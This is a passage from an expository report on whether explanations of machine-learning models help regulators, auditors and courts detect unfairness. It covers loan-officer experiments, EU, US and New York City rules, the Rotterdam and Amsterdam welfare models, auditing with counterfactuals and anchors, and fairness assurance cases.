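All these experiments showed participants the explanation, but in practice a loan officer or manager can often choose whether to open it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied this choice with participants who acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI system had classified as low risk and the other as high risk. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), was to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific for the main experiment.

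Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. Participants could choose to see the risk prediction and, separately, an explanation of it. Some explanations used SHAP to show that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk prediction.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. A bonus tied to repayment made people more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that avoidance of explanations rose by 8.8 percentage points. The increase was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking for unfairness.

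This looks like deliberate avoidance because the effect almost disappeared when the researcher replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, and it faded when participants expected a purely financial explanation. But many people with a fixed bonus skipped the explanation too, so the financial incentive accounts for only a small part of the people who skipped it. The others may have been uninterested or thought the prediction told them enough.

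Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations, because seeing them did affect decisions. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most people who learned of the bias still did not treat the borrowers equally.

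Other participants could pay to reduce a decision-maker's bonus. They took an average of 13.3% of earnings from decision-makers who stood to gain from repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the recommendation.

A second experiment found that people can also neglect explanations innocently, because they don't realise how useful they would be. Participants saw a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said how much they would pay to find out whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they would know to distrust the label if it was based on the gap. Instead, the amount they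 would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher guided them through the reasoning. An official who knows that some records are misleading could similarly fail to realise that an explanation would show whether those records affected the model's decision.

### Applying the results to officials

None of these studies tested regulators, legislators or other public officials. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they studied online workers rather than the judges who would use such a tool, and the participants in the loan study were not financial experts. The results are direct evidence about members of the public who spend a few minutes on unfamiliar decisions for small payments.

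Officials would probably fail in some of the same ways. A reader has to know who studies at a university to recognise it as a proxy for gender, and an official faced with hundreds of inputs will not know enough about all of them to spot every proxy. One participant in the loan study suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not work out from the charts whether the model was discriminating. A regulator, however, can demand the correlations and approval rates, which the participants learned only if the researchers disclosed them.

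The tendency to go along with a biased model may carry over less well to officials. An official who has weeks to review a model, a statistician to consult and a duty to give reasons has much more reason to question it than someone paid five pence per answer. But professional experience does not guarantee good decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which found that AI systems that explain their reasoning can lead to worse decisions than those that give only a recommendation. That study was not about fairness, but its participants were closer to professional reviewers than those in the other experiments.

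Bank boards and regulators also have different incentives. Like the participants whose bonus depended on repayment, a bank's board profits from accurate predictions and may prefer not to know how the model makes them. A regulator does not earn more when borrowers repay, but might have other reasons not to look, such as the extra work that finding discrimination would create. Chan's experiment did not test such motives.

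The participants also had a different task from regulators. They judged individual predictions, whereas a regulator decides whether to approve a model or which of several to prefer. Schoeffer and colleagues came closest to testing this choice, but each of their participants saw only one of the two models. A direct test would give officials pairs of models whose gaps and error rates the researchers already knew. Some officials would see attributions, some error rates by group, and some both. The researchers would then count how often officials in each condition chose the fairer model.

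## Explanations in law and in public decisions

Several laws already entitle people to some explanation of decisions made with the help of a model, while others require organisations to compare outcomes across groups. The two kinds of rule produce different evidence. The reasons for one refusal can reveal a mistake in the applicant's record or an unlawful ground, but they are not enough to calculate approval rates for men and women.

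These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | What it requires | In application? | Compares outcomes across groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that let an organisation interpret a system's output | From December 2027 or August 2028 | In part |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation to the person affected | Since August 2026, but with uncertain reach | No |
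| EU data protection law, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Yes | No |
| US credit law | The main reasons for refusing credit | Yes | No |
| New York City's hiring law | A yearly audit with published selection rates | Yes | Yes |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III says include those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 13 requires the company that provides such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, called the *deployer*, to interpret its output. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. A bank using a credit-scoring system would learn more about its fairness from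 the performance figures than from the explanations.

Article 13 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Providers therefore have no agreed standard for how transparent a system must be.

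Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amended timetable, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed, so a deployer could argue that there are no high-risk systems until December 2027. The deployer may also lack the information for a good explanation, because providers do not yet have to supply it.

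Even a perfect explanation under Article 86 would cover only one decision. An applicant might learn that the bank's model counted part-time work against her, but she would not learn that it approves men at twice the rate of women.

The Act also obliges providers of high-risk systems to look for biases and correct them, though it sets no maximum gap between groups. An organisation can measure a gap only if it knows who belongs to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The 2026 regulation relaxes this restriction so that deployers and providers of other AI systems can too. This change may improve fairness more than either article on explanations, because it lets more organisations compare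 outcomes directly.

### Access to the logic of an automated decision

When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires. The case arose when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances inadequate.

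The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers the information a trade secret must disclose it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

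An explanation that meets this standard can still fail to reveal discrimination. The woman in the earlier bank example scored 0.60, below the cut-off of 0.65. The bank could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan. She could act on that, but she would not learn that the bank would have approved a man with her income.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

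American lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning became common. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or say how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered, but the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can simply say "length of residence".

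The official commentary on the rules allows more than one way to select the reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as in this made-up case:

| | Income | Length of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
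| Average near the pass mark | 35 | 40 |
| Shortfall | 15 | 10 |
| Average among all applicants | 30 | 50 |
| Shortfall | 10 | 20 |

Income is the main reason under one method, and credit history is the main reason under the other. DeepLIFT, a newer method, has the same problem because its results depend on a reference input. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so when a model has dozens of inputs, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

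A notice that gives income and credit history as reasons is not evidence that the lender treats men and women equally, although a notice that gave marital status would be strong evidence against the lender. Many lenders could not easily check for equal treatment themselves, because outside mortgage lending the rules generally prohibit them from asking about an applicant's sex or race.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

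New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires audits of automated hiring tools but does not require anyone to explain how the tools work. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. The auditor does the same for combinations such as Hispanic women.

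The earlier employment test scored every woman 10 points too low. An attribution to sex missed this problem, but such an audit would reveal it, with a ratio of 0.75. However, the law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the test.

If the employer added 10 points to every woman's score, the ratio would be a perfect 1.00, even though federal law bans the adjustment. The audit also does not record who was qualified, so it cannot test equal opportunity. A regulator would need evidence about the process to find the unlawful adjustment, and evidence about job performance to determine whether the tool overlooks good candidates.

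The law has also been easy to avoid. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide that a tool falls outside it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

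### Whether an explanation can show that a model obeys the law

European law prohibits *direct* and *indirect discrimination*, which broadly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (Vale, El-Sharif and Ali, 2022) examines whether explanations of a model already in use could satisfy the legal definitions. An analyst produces *post hoc* explanations, using methods such as SHAP and LIME, after training a model that is too complex to read directly. Vale and colleagues conclude that these explanations are often useful but too limited to be the sole guarantee of fair outcomes in high-stakes decisions. They also criticise the law as inadequate for decisions by algorithms.

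A large attribution to sex could support a claim of direct discrimination, but a small one might only reflect the choice of method. For indirect discrimination, a court must know how the rule affects each group and whether the organisation can justify it. The loan model that used only full-time work had an attribution of zero for sex, but a court would still want to know why the bank approved twice as many men as women.

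In *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue that post hoc explanations only estimate what a model does, and that slightly different data can produce a completely different explanation. They want policy makers to define "no-go" zones where organisations may not rely on these explanations, and to consider compulsory audits and standards for explainability for high-impact uses.

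They instead prefer models that people can understand directly, and they present a method called Fiins as a way to build such models from about three to seven inputs. All three work for PolyML, the company behind Fiins, which is a reason for caution about their claims for the method. Other researchers, though, share many of their criticisms of post hoc methods.

One of their own examples shows the limits of the alternative. They describe an easily understood rule that approves a loan if the applicant's salary in thousands of dollars, minus their age, is more than 20. A 30-year-old needs to earn more than $50,000 and a 60-year-old more than $80,000. Anyone can see that the rule penalises age, which is an advantage over a neural network, but being clear doesn't make the rule any fairer. If it used years since leaving school instead, a reader would have to recognise that as a proxy for age.

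### Boards and insurers

Company boards and insurance regulators often see a model through charts its developers prepared. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing, warn that many organisations now treat such charts as evidence that a model is fair. Their main example is the *partial dependence plot*. To plot the value for age 20, the software sets every customer's age to 20, runs the model on the altered records and averages the predictions. It repeats this for every other age. A flat line seems to show that age makes no difference to the predictions.

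The weakness is that many of the altered records describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a 20-year-old with decades of driving experience. A developer can change the model's predictions only for those records. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of young and older drivers. Half the young drivers have two years of experience and the other half have five, while half the older drivers have five years and the other half have 40. An asterisk marks a combination that no customer has.

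| Years of driving | Share of customers | Young: before | Young: after | Older: before | Older: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | £900 | £900 | £500* | £1,300* |
| 5 | 50% | £900 | £900 | £500 | £500 |
| 40 | 25% | £900* | £100* | £500 | £500 |
| Value in the plot | | £900 | £700 | £500 | £700 |

The plot shows a £400 gap before the change and none after it, but every real customer pays the same price as before. Young drivers with five years of experience still pay £400 more than older drivers with the same experience. Marginal SHAP relies on similar artificial records. In this example, the average attribution to age among young drivers would fall from £200 to zero, although the average absolute attribution would be £100.

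Huang and Hooker found that this kind of manipulation worked on machine-learning models for insurance pricing and changed the predictions for actual policyholders very little. The plots can also mislead a board when nobody has manipulated the model, because they still average over the same unrealistic records. Huang and Hooker advise boards to compare the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, to check one explanation method against another, and to employ people who can challenge the charts. In the example, a table of average prices by age would have exposed the problem immediately.

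### Explanations as a way to challenge decisions

These criticisms don't rule out a right to an explanation, because explanations can serve purposes other than proving that a model is fair. Someone who may lose her benefits because an appointment was wrongly recorded as missed needs to know that the appointment counted, but not how the model treats women in general. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice similarly connected the right to information with the right to contest an automated decision.

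*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) lists several purposes for explanations, including helping people to contest decisions, preventing bias, helping staff to work with a model, and treating people with respect. Each purpose needs different information. Respect might require only a notice that the organisation uses a model and has audited it, while staff who act on predictions may need to know which inputs mattered.

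This is a good defence of Article 86, the GDPR and the American notices, but it limits what an organisation can claim for them. A bank that gives every applicant an accurate reason has respected an individual right, but its model may still be unfair. The right also relies on the person with the least information to challenge the decision. A lawyer or campaign group could notice a pattern in the explanations given to many applicants, but would then need the bank's approval rates to confirm it.

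### Experiments in writing the rules

A right to an explanation is of little use if developers comply by producing explanations nobody can understand. Nahar and colleagues spent ten weeks trying to write a better rule. A sociology student drafted a policy each week, and a computer science student tried to comply with it, sometimes by looking for loopholes. Researchers from both fields advised them.

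The early drafts focused on familiar concerns, such as listing every protected characteristic a model used. They also demanded a "step-by-step" account of the model's decisions, which the computer science student did not know how to provide. A later draft limited explanations to three lines of text, and the explanations got worse. In one test for loopholes, the same student deliberately built a biased model for predicting sepsis and described its heavy reliance on age as a reasonable response to higher rates among older people. The others sensed that something was wrong and found the bias by asking questions.

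In the sixth week, the group realised that a developer should have to test an explanation on people to show that they understand it. The policies became much clearer, but the final draft still left out this requirement. Nahar and colleagues are optimistic that small teams can write workable rules, but their evidence comes from one pair of students who had expert help, and the group judged its own drafts.

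A larger experiment, reported in *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. The researchers gave 124 graduate students a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. Most of the students had worked or done research in data science or software. Each had to write explanations of the model under one of six policies. These were short and detailed versions of three policies: one meant to preserve dignity, one meant to help people work with AI, and one with no stated purpose.

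Almost all the students (98%) highlighted parts of the photograph that had influenced the model, often without saying how to read the result. The researchers judged only 2% of the explanations clear and accessible to people without technical training, such as patients and nurses. Neither the detailed policy nor a stated purpose noticeably changed this. Almost no one named the organisation responsible for the system, although the first sentence of every policy required it. The detailed policy did lead more students to describe how to report problems and what would reduce misuse, but compliance was still low.

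The students also overestimated their success. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their explanations were accessible, but the researchers agreed in only two cases. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, a short report on the same experiment, Tjaden (2025) adds that 58% of students with the short policy claimed their explanation served its purpose, compared with 28% of those with the detailed one. Only students with the detailed policy had been asked for evidence of this.

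The experiment did not test whether anyone could detect unfairness, and students doing an assignment may take less care than a company facing a fine. But a regulator should not assume that a legal phrase like "clear and meaningful" will make explanations clear or meaningful. Abba Omar and colleagues recommend combining such rules with training or enforcement.

### Rotterdam's welfare investigations

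People in the Netherlands who cannot find work and have no unemployment insurance left can receive long-term assistance from their municipality, which periodically checks that they are still eligible. Rotterdam used a model to help choose whom to investigate. The model used gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, and had 315 inputs. In 2019 it led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations, though it was officially still a pilot. The city stopped using it in 2021. Two years later, journalists coordinated by Lighthouse Reports published an analysis showing that the model performed poorly and disproportionately selected people from vulnerable groups.

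Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, asked whether explanations could have prevented the harm. They used a safety engineering method that examines the whole organisation, not just its software. They identified five hazards and considered the best that any explanation method could do about each.

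| Hazard | In Rotterdam | Could explanations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Staff had chosen many of the past cases that the model learned from, so some groups may have been overrepresented | Only by prompting staff to reconsider the inputs |
| Misunderstood predictions | Staff could not see why the model had selected someone | Yes, in part |
| Secrecy | The city did not tell people that a model had selected them | No |
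| Late complaints | People who depend on benefits may be afraid to complain | Yes, in part |
| Repeated investigations | The model could select someone again after an investigation had found nothing wrong | No |

The two partial successes concern understanding and contesting decisions, which supports the case for explanations as an individual right. Even there, the practical problems were serious. When Buszydlik and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for the Rotterdam model, some required changes to as many as 70 inputs, too many to help someone trying to keep their benefits. People also cannot ask why a model selected them if they do not know it exists.

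Searching the inputs for bias would also have been difficult. The journalists found that the model was biased against single mothers, a group defined by a combination of about five inputs. With 315 inputs, there are 49,455 possible pairs and far more combinations of five. An auditor who already suspected a bias against single mothers could simply have compared how often the model selected them with how often it selected other people.

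Rotterdam had built tools to test the model for disparate impact, but its staff never used them. The city's data scientists had also ranked the inputs by importance, with age at the top. The analysis of the five hazards is a thought experiment, since nobody tried these explanations in Rotterdam. The failure to run the tests was simpler, and no explanation method would have corrected it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

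Amsterdam took fairness much more seriously. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* describes how the city developed Smart Check, a model that selected new welfare applications for closer investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so staff could see exactly how much each input contributed. The developers used 15 inputs, left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

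The city then tested the model on past cases and compared how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups. The model wrongly flagged applicants of non-Dutch background more often than others. To correct this, the developers *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others when the model learns. In the new tests, the difference largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time against Dutch nationals and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

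Smart Check met most of the conditions that critics of post hoc explanations ask for. It was readable, had few inputs, and showed each input's exact contribution instead of an estimate. Even so, the city found both biases by counting wrongful flags in each group, and found the second only because it repeated the count on new applicants. The city abandoned the project at the end of 2023.

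## What explanations can add to an audit and to an assurance argument

Amsterdam could count wrongful flags because it ran Smart Check itself and held the records. An outside auditor often has only a company's answers to questions about a secret model. Explanations may be most valuable to such an auditor, because one explanation can sometimes replace hundreds of test cases. But the auditor has to trust whoever supplies the explanation and then connect it to the claim that the model is fair.

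### How an explanation can shorten an audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who knows the type of model a company uses but not its details. The auditor sends the company made-up records one at a time. For each record, the company returns the model's decision and an explanation of an agreed kind.

The auditor wants to know whether the model has *feature sensitivity* to an input such as sex. Two records that are identical except for sex form a *responsive pair* if the model makes different decisions about them. The model is sensitive to sex if at least one responsive pair exists. Feature sensitivity is functional dependence, applied to decisions instead of scores.

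The simplest audit uses no explanations and tests random pairs. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of all pairs are responsive. The chance that $m$ random pairs include none of them is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$$

If a model responds to sex in a fraction $\epsilon$ of pairs, testing about $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs is enough to keep the auditor's risk of missing this at about $\delta$. At a 5% risk, the auditor needs about 300 pairs if the model responds to sex in 1% of pairs, and about 3,000 if it does so in 0.1%.

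For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show whether the classifier uses a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose a bank gives applicants 4 points for each £10,000 of income, gives men 3 extra points, and lends at 14.5 points. A woman who earns £30,000 has 12 points and is refused. On a graph of income (in units of £10,000) against sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), the applicants who score exactly 14.5 lie on a straight line. The shortest route from the woman's position to that line meets it at a right angle, so it changes income and sex in the ratio of their weights, 4 to 3. The nearest counterfactual therefore raises her income by £4,000 and moves her sex 0.3 of the way from woman to man, which brings her to 13.6 + 0.9 = 14.5 points.

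The same geometry holds for any number of inputs. If $x$ is the original record, $x'$ is its nearest counterfactual and $w$ is the list of weights, then

$$x - x' = c\,w$$

for some number $c$ that is not zero. The counterfactual changes sex if the weight of sex is not zero, and leaves it alone otherwise. The auditor doesn't need to learn the exact weights or the cut-off.

The proof depends on allowing values such as 0.3 for sex. Wachter and colleagues ruled out such values for race, which makes sense for explanations that people will read. If an auditor also rules them out for sex, and counts a change of sex as the same distance as £10,000 of income, the nearest counterfactual for this woman is an income of £36,250 with no change of sex. Yet a man who earned £30,000 would score 15 and get the loan, so an auditor who relied on that counterfactual would wrongly clear the model.

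Other explanations save the auditor fewer queries. An *anchor* describes a region of similar cases in which the model almost always makes the same decision. In the worst case, anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves, but typical anchors more than halved the number of queries in an experiment on the Adult data.

For a decision tree, the explanation can be the path of questions that led to the decision. Yadav and colleagues compared an auditor who sees these paths with one who tests at random. These are average numbers of queries for detecting sensitivity to sex:

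| Data | Levels in the tree | Nodes in the tree | With paths | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison makes the paths look somewhat more useful than they are. The first auditor stops as soon as sex appears in a path, but a tree can split on sex and then make the same decision either way. The random tester stops only after finding a pair with different decisions, which is what the definition requires.

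### What the answer certifies

Even a correct finding that a model is sensitive to sex is little evidence of how much sex affects its decisions. A linear classifier is sensitive if its weight on sex is anything other than zero. The random tests on the smaller Adult tree imply that changing sex changed the decision in fewer than 1% of pairs, but the auditor would report the same sensitivity for a model that rejected every woman.

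A finding of no sensitivity is stronger, because it rules out direct use of the input everywhere. But the loan model that used only full-time work would pass this audit while approving men at twice the rate of women. Yadav and colleagues distinguish feature sensitivity from demographic parity, which depends on who applies. An auditor could test neighbourhood or working hours in the same way, but would first have to suspect that they are proxies.

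The one-query result also doesn't extend to the ventilator networks, which are not linear, so a regulator would have to test them by changing patients' recorded gender.

### When the supplier may not be truthful

All these guarantees assume that the company answers honestly. Companies have reasons not to, and a company that controls both the model and the explanations can make the explanations understate how much the model relies on a sensitive attribute.

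If the company answers every query using a different model from the one it has in use, the auditor cannot detect this, whatever the queries. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the company could instead give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

A company might have to report decisions truthfully, because the auditor already knows some of them, but still be able to supply false explanations. The auditor can check a counterfactual by submitting it as a new record to see whether the decision changes. Checking that it is the nearest counterfactual is harder, because the auditor has to search for closer ones.

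Checking an explanation can take more testing than the explanation saves. The standard bound requires about 18,000 sampled cases to estimate how often an anchor's claim is true, with a margin of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence. Random testing would need only about 300 pairs to detect a model that responded to sex in 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who seriously suspects false anchors should ignore them and test the model directly.

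*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor with less power, such as a group of rejected job applicants who can pool the decisions and explanations they received but cannot choose new records to test. The group treats each explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to hold in some region around the applicant. For example, a company might tell an applicant that it rejects people with similar qualifications who have less than three years' experience. The group can check this by finding other applicants in that region and seeing whether the rule predicts the company's decisions about them.

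This works only if the region contains enough people. Let $\lambda$ be the share of all applicants in the smallest region that any explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of applicants the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and they give a method that achieves this rate. If a region contains one applicant in 100,000, a group of 1,000 applicants will probably contain nobody else from it, so the auditor couldn't tell if the company had invented the explanation.

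The region an explanation covers can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which people lie on three nested spheres, and the model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and rejects everyone on the middle one. For someone on the outer sphere, a linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion.

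Real applicants' data do not lie on nested spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be checkable for tables with few inputs. The result also doesn't cover SHAP, because a Shapley value comes with no region in which it should hold. This leaves applicants without even this basic check on a SHAP explanation. Passing the check would not be enough to justify trust, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead.

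Auditors therefore need more access to the model. A regulator who can run the model on chosen records does not have to wait for applicants to appear in a small region. With the model's code and data, the regulator can also calculate the explanations independently.

### What data cannot settle without causal assumptions

Popoola and Sheppard make a more general argument against relying on explanations for assurance. They call a model's explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same distribution of explanations regardless of their group. They argue that any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can give identical explanations for two models, one fair in this sense and one unfair. They conclude that such methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness".

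Their second argument concerns causation. Under the definition, an auditor must compare a person's explanation with the one the same person would get as a member of another group, but each person in the data belongs to only one. The auditor can create an artificial counterpart, match the person with someone similar, or use a causal model of how the data arose. All three require assumptions that the auditor cannot verify from the data. An auditor who matches a woman who works part time with a man who works part time is treating working hours as a relevant difference between applicants. If working hours are a proxy for sex, the matching removes part of the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

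This is a good reason not to accept explanations as a certificate of fairness, but an auditor can still test for direct functional dependence by experiment. If 300 randomly chosen pairs of realistic records all get matching decisions, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs would differ. The auditor can also compare approval rates or errors between groups, but needs causal assumptions to explain why those rates differ or to decide which differences between applicants should count as relevant.

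### Assurance cases

A regulator needs several kinds of evidence and a way to combine them. Engineers in fields such as aviation have faced a similar problem for decades, and they often use an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is good enough for a stated use in a stated setting. They start with a top claim, such as "this system is fair enough to use for hiring", and divide it into more specific sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

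Hauer, Adler and Zweig explain in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* how a company could choose the tests for such a case. Developers, lawyers, ethicists and members of the affected groups first collect examples of decisions they would consider unfair. They then choose fairness measures that would detect such decisions, and set a threshold for each measure. For a hiring system, one test might be to swap the gender on real applications and check whether the results change.

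The thresholds depend on how the company samples people. Suppose a system is wrong for 5% of people in the majority and 20% of people in a minority. If the minority makes up a tenth of the test sample, the overall error rate is 6.5%, but if the two groups are equally represented, it is 12.5%. Hauer and colleagues suggest that a company might need a separate threshold for each kind of sample. Reporting the error rate for each group would be even clearer.

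Their hiring example also shows why the choice of top claim matters. The company wants a system that is fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. A system could meet that goal simply because rejected applicants never find out how it works, so a regulator should insist on a top claim about how the system treats people.

A fairness argument can easily omit whole topics. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* offers a fairness template for digital mental health services that covers mitigating bias, avoiding exclusion, avoiding discrimination and having an equitable impact. An app could be equally accurate for every group and still exclude people who cannot afford a suitable phone, and no attribution would reveal that exclusion. The template is a starting point for discussion with the people affected, not a checklist. Explainability has a separate template with its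 own top claim.

*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies an assurance argument to a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers selected 42,000 records from 476,000 and kept the 20 measurements that appeared most often. They filled in missing values with averages from other patients, then judged the models by overall accuracy and a related score. They also calculated how important each measurement was to the predictions.

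Kaas and colleagues argue that each of these choices needs justification. For example, if doctors measure some groups less often, filling the gaps with averages will make patients in those groups look more typical than they are, and could hide those at high risk. A list of important measurements would not reveal this. The choice of explanation method also needs justification, because some methods can mask unfair predictions.

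### Collecting the evidence

An assurance case also has to remain true after the system changes. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) presents software that records test results and links them to the relevant claims. The software draws on documents that many developers already write, such as *data cards* (a dataset's origins and gaps) and *model cards* (a model's intended use and performance).

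They demonstrate the approach with FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The top claim concerns fair treatment of news from richer and poorer parts of the world. FinBERT's reported accuracy was 88% on its original test data but 57% on Indian financial news. In their own tests, the standard fairness measures showed no significant difference between groups.

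They then used LIME and integrated gradients to examine a report that new car registrations had fallen by 97%, which FinBERT confidently classified as positive. To test whether the phrase "across Europe" had made the report seem more favourable, they replaced Europe with Asia or Africa, but the prediction stayed positive. Removing a sentence about 1.68 million new cars changed the prediction to negative. They concluded that FinBERT had a problem with reliability, not fairness.

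This is a sensible way to use explanations, because the attributions suggested what to test and the altered sentences provided the evidence. But the conclusion covers only one report. A model that is unreliable about Indian companies in particular could still disadvantage them, so the drop in accuracy deserves more attention in the fairness argument than the attributions.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes work with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun that measures an explanation's value by how much it improves a specific decision. An ideal decision-maker who already understood how the inputs relate to the outcome would gain nothing from a feature attribution, because the attribution contains no information about the outcome that isn't already in the inputs. Real people can still benefit if it helps them notice something they would have missed. Anyone who includes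 attributions in an assurance case should therefore be able to say which decision the attributions are meant to improve.

### A fairness argument for the two ventilator models

The CNN in the ventilator comparison had near-zero attributions to gender, ethnicity and age, while the DNN had larger ones for gender and age. In related work on taking patients off ventilators, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, built a safety argument that included evidence from explanations. They concluded that explanations are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. Explanations are also valuable but not sufficient for assuring fairness, which requires comparing groups as well.

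Suppose a hospital wants to use the CNN. The top claim might be: "The CNN is fair enough to advise this hospital's intensive care staff on when a patient can come off a ventilator." The argument would assume that staff make the final decision and that the hospital's patients resemble those in the evaluation data. It could have these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What attributions add |
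|---|---|---|
| The fairness measures suit this decision | Reasons agreed with clinicians and patients | Nothing |
| The records are accurate and represent each group | Data checks | A prompt to investigate surprising inputs |
| The network uses clinically sensible inputs | Clinicians' review of the attributions | Most of the evidence |
| Changing gender, ethnicity or age does not change the advice without a clinical reason | Reruns with those entries changed | A first indication |
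| Errors are about equally common in each group | Error rates by group | Nothing |
| Any remaining differences have an acceptable cause | Causal analysis | A list of inputs to examine |
| The system stays fair in use | Monitoring | A possible warning that the network's behaviour has changed |

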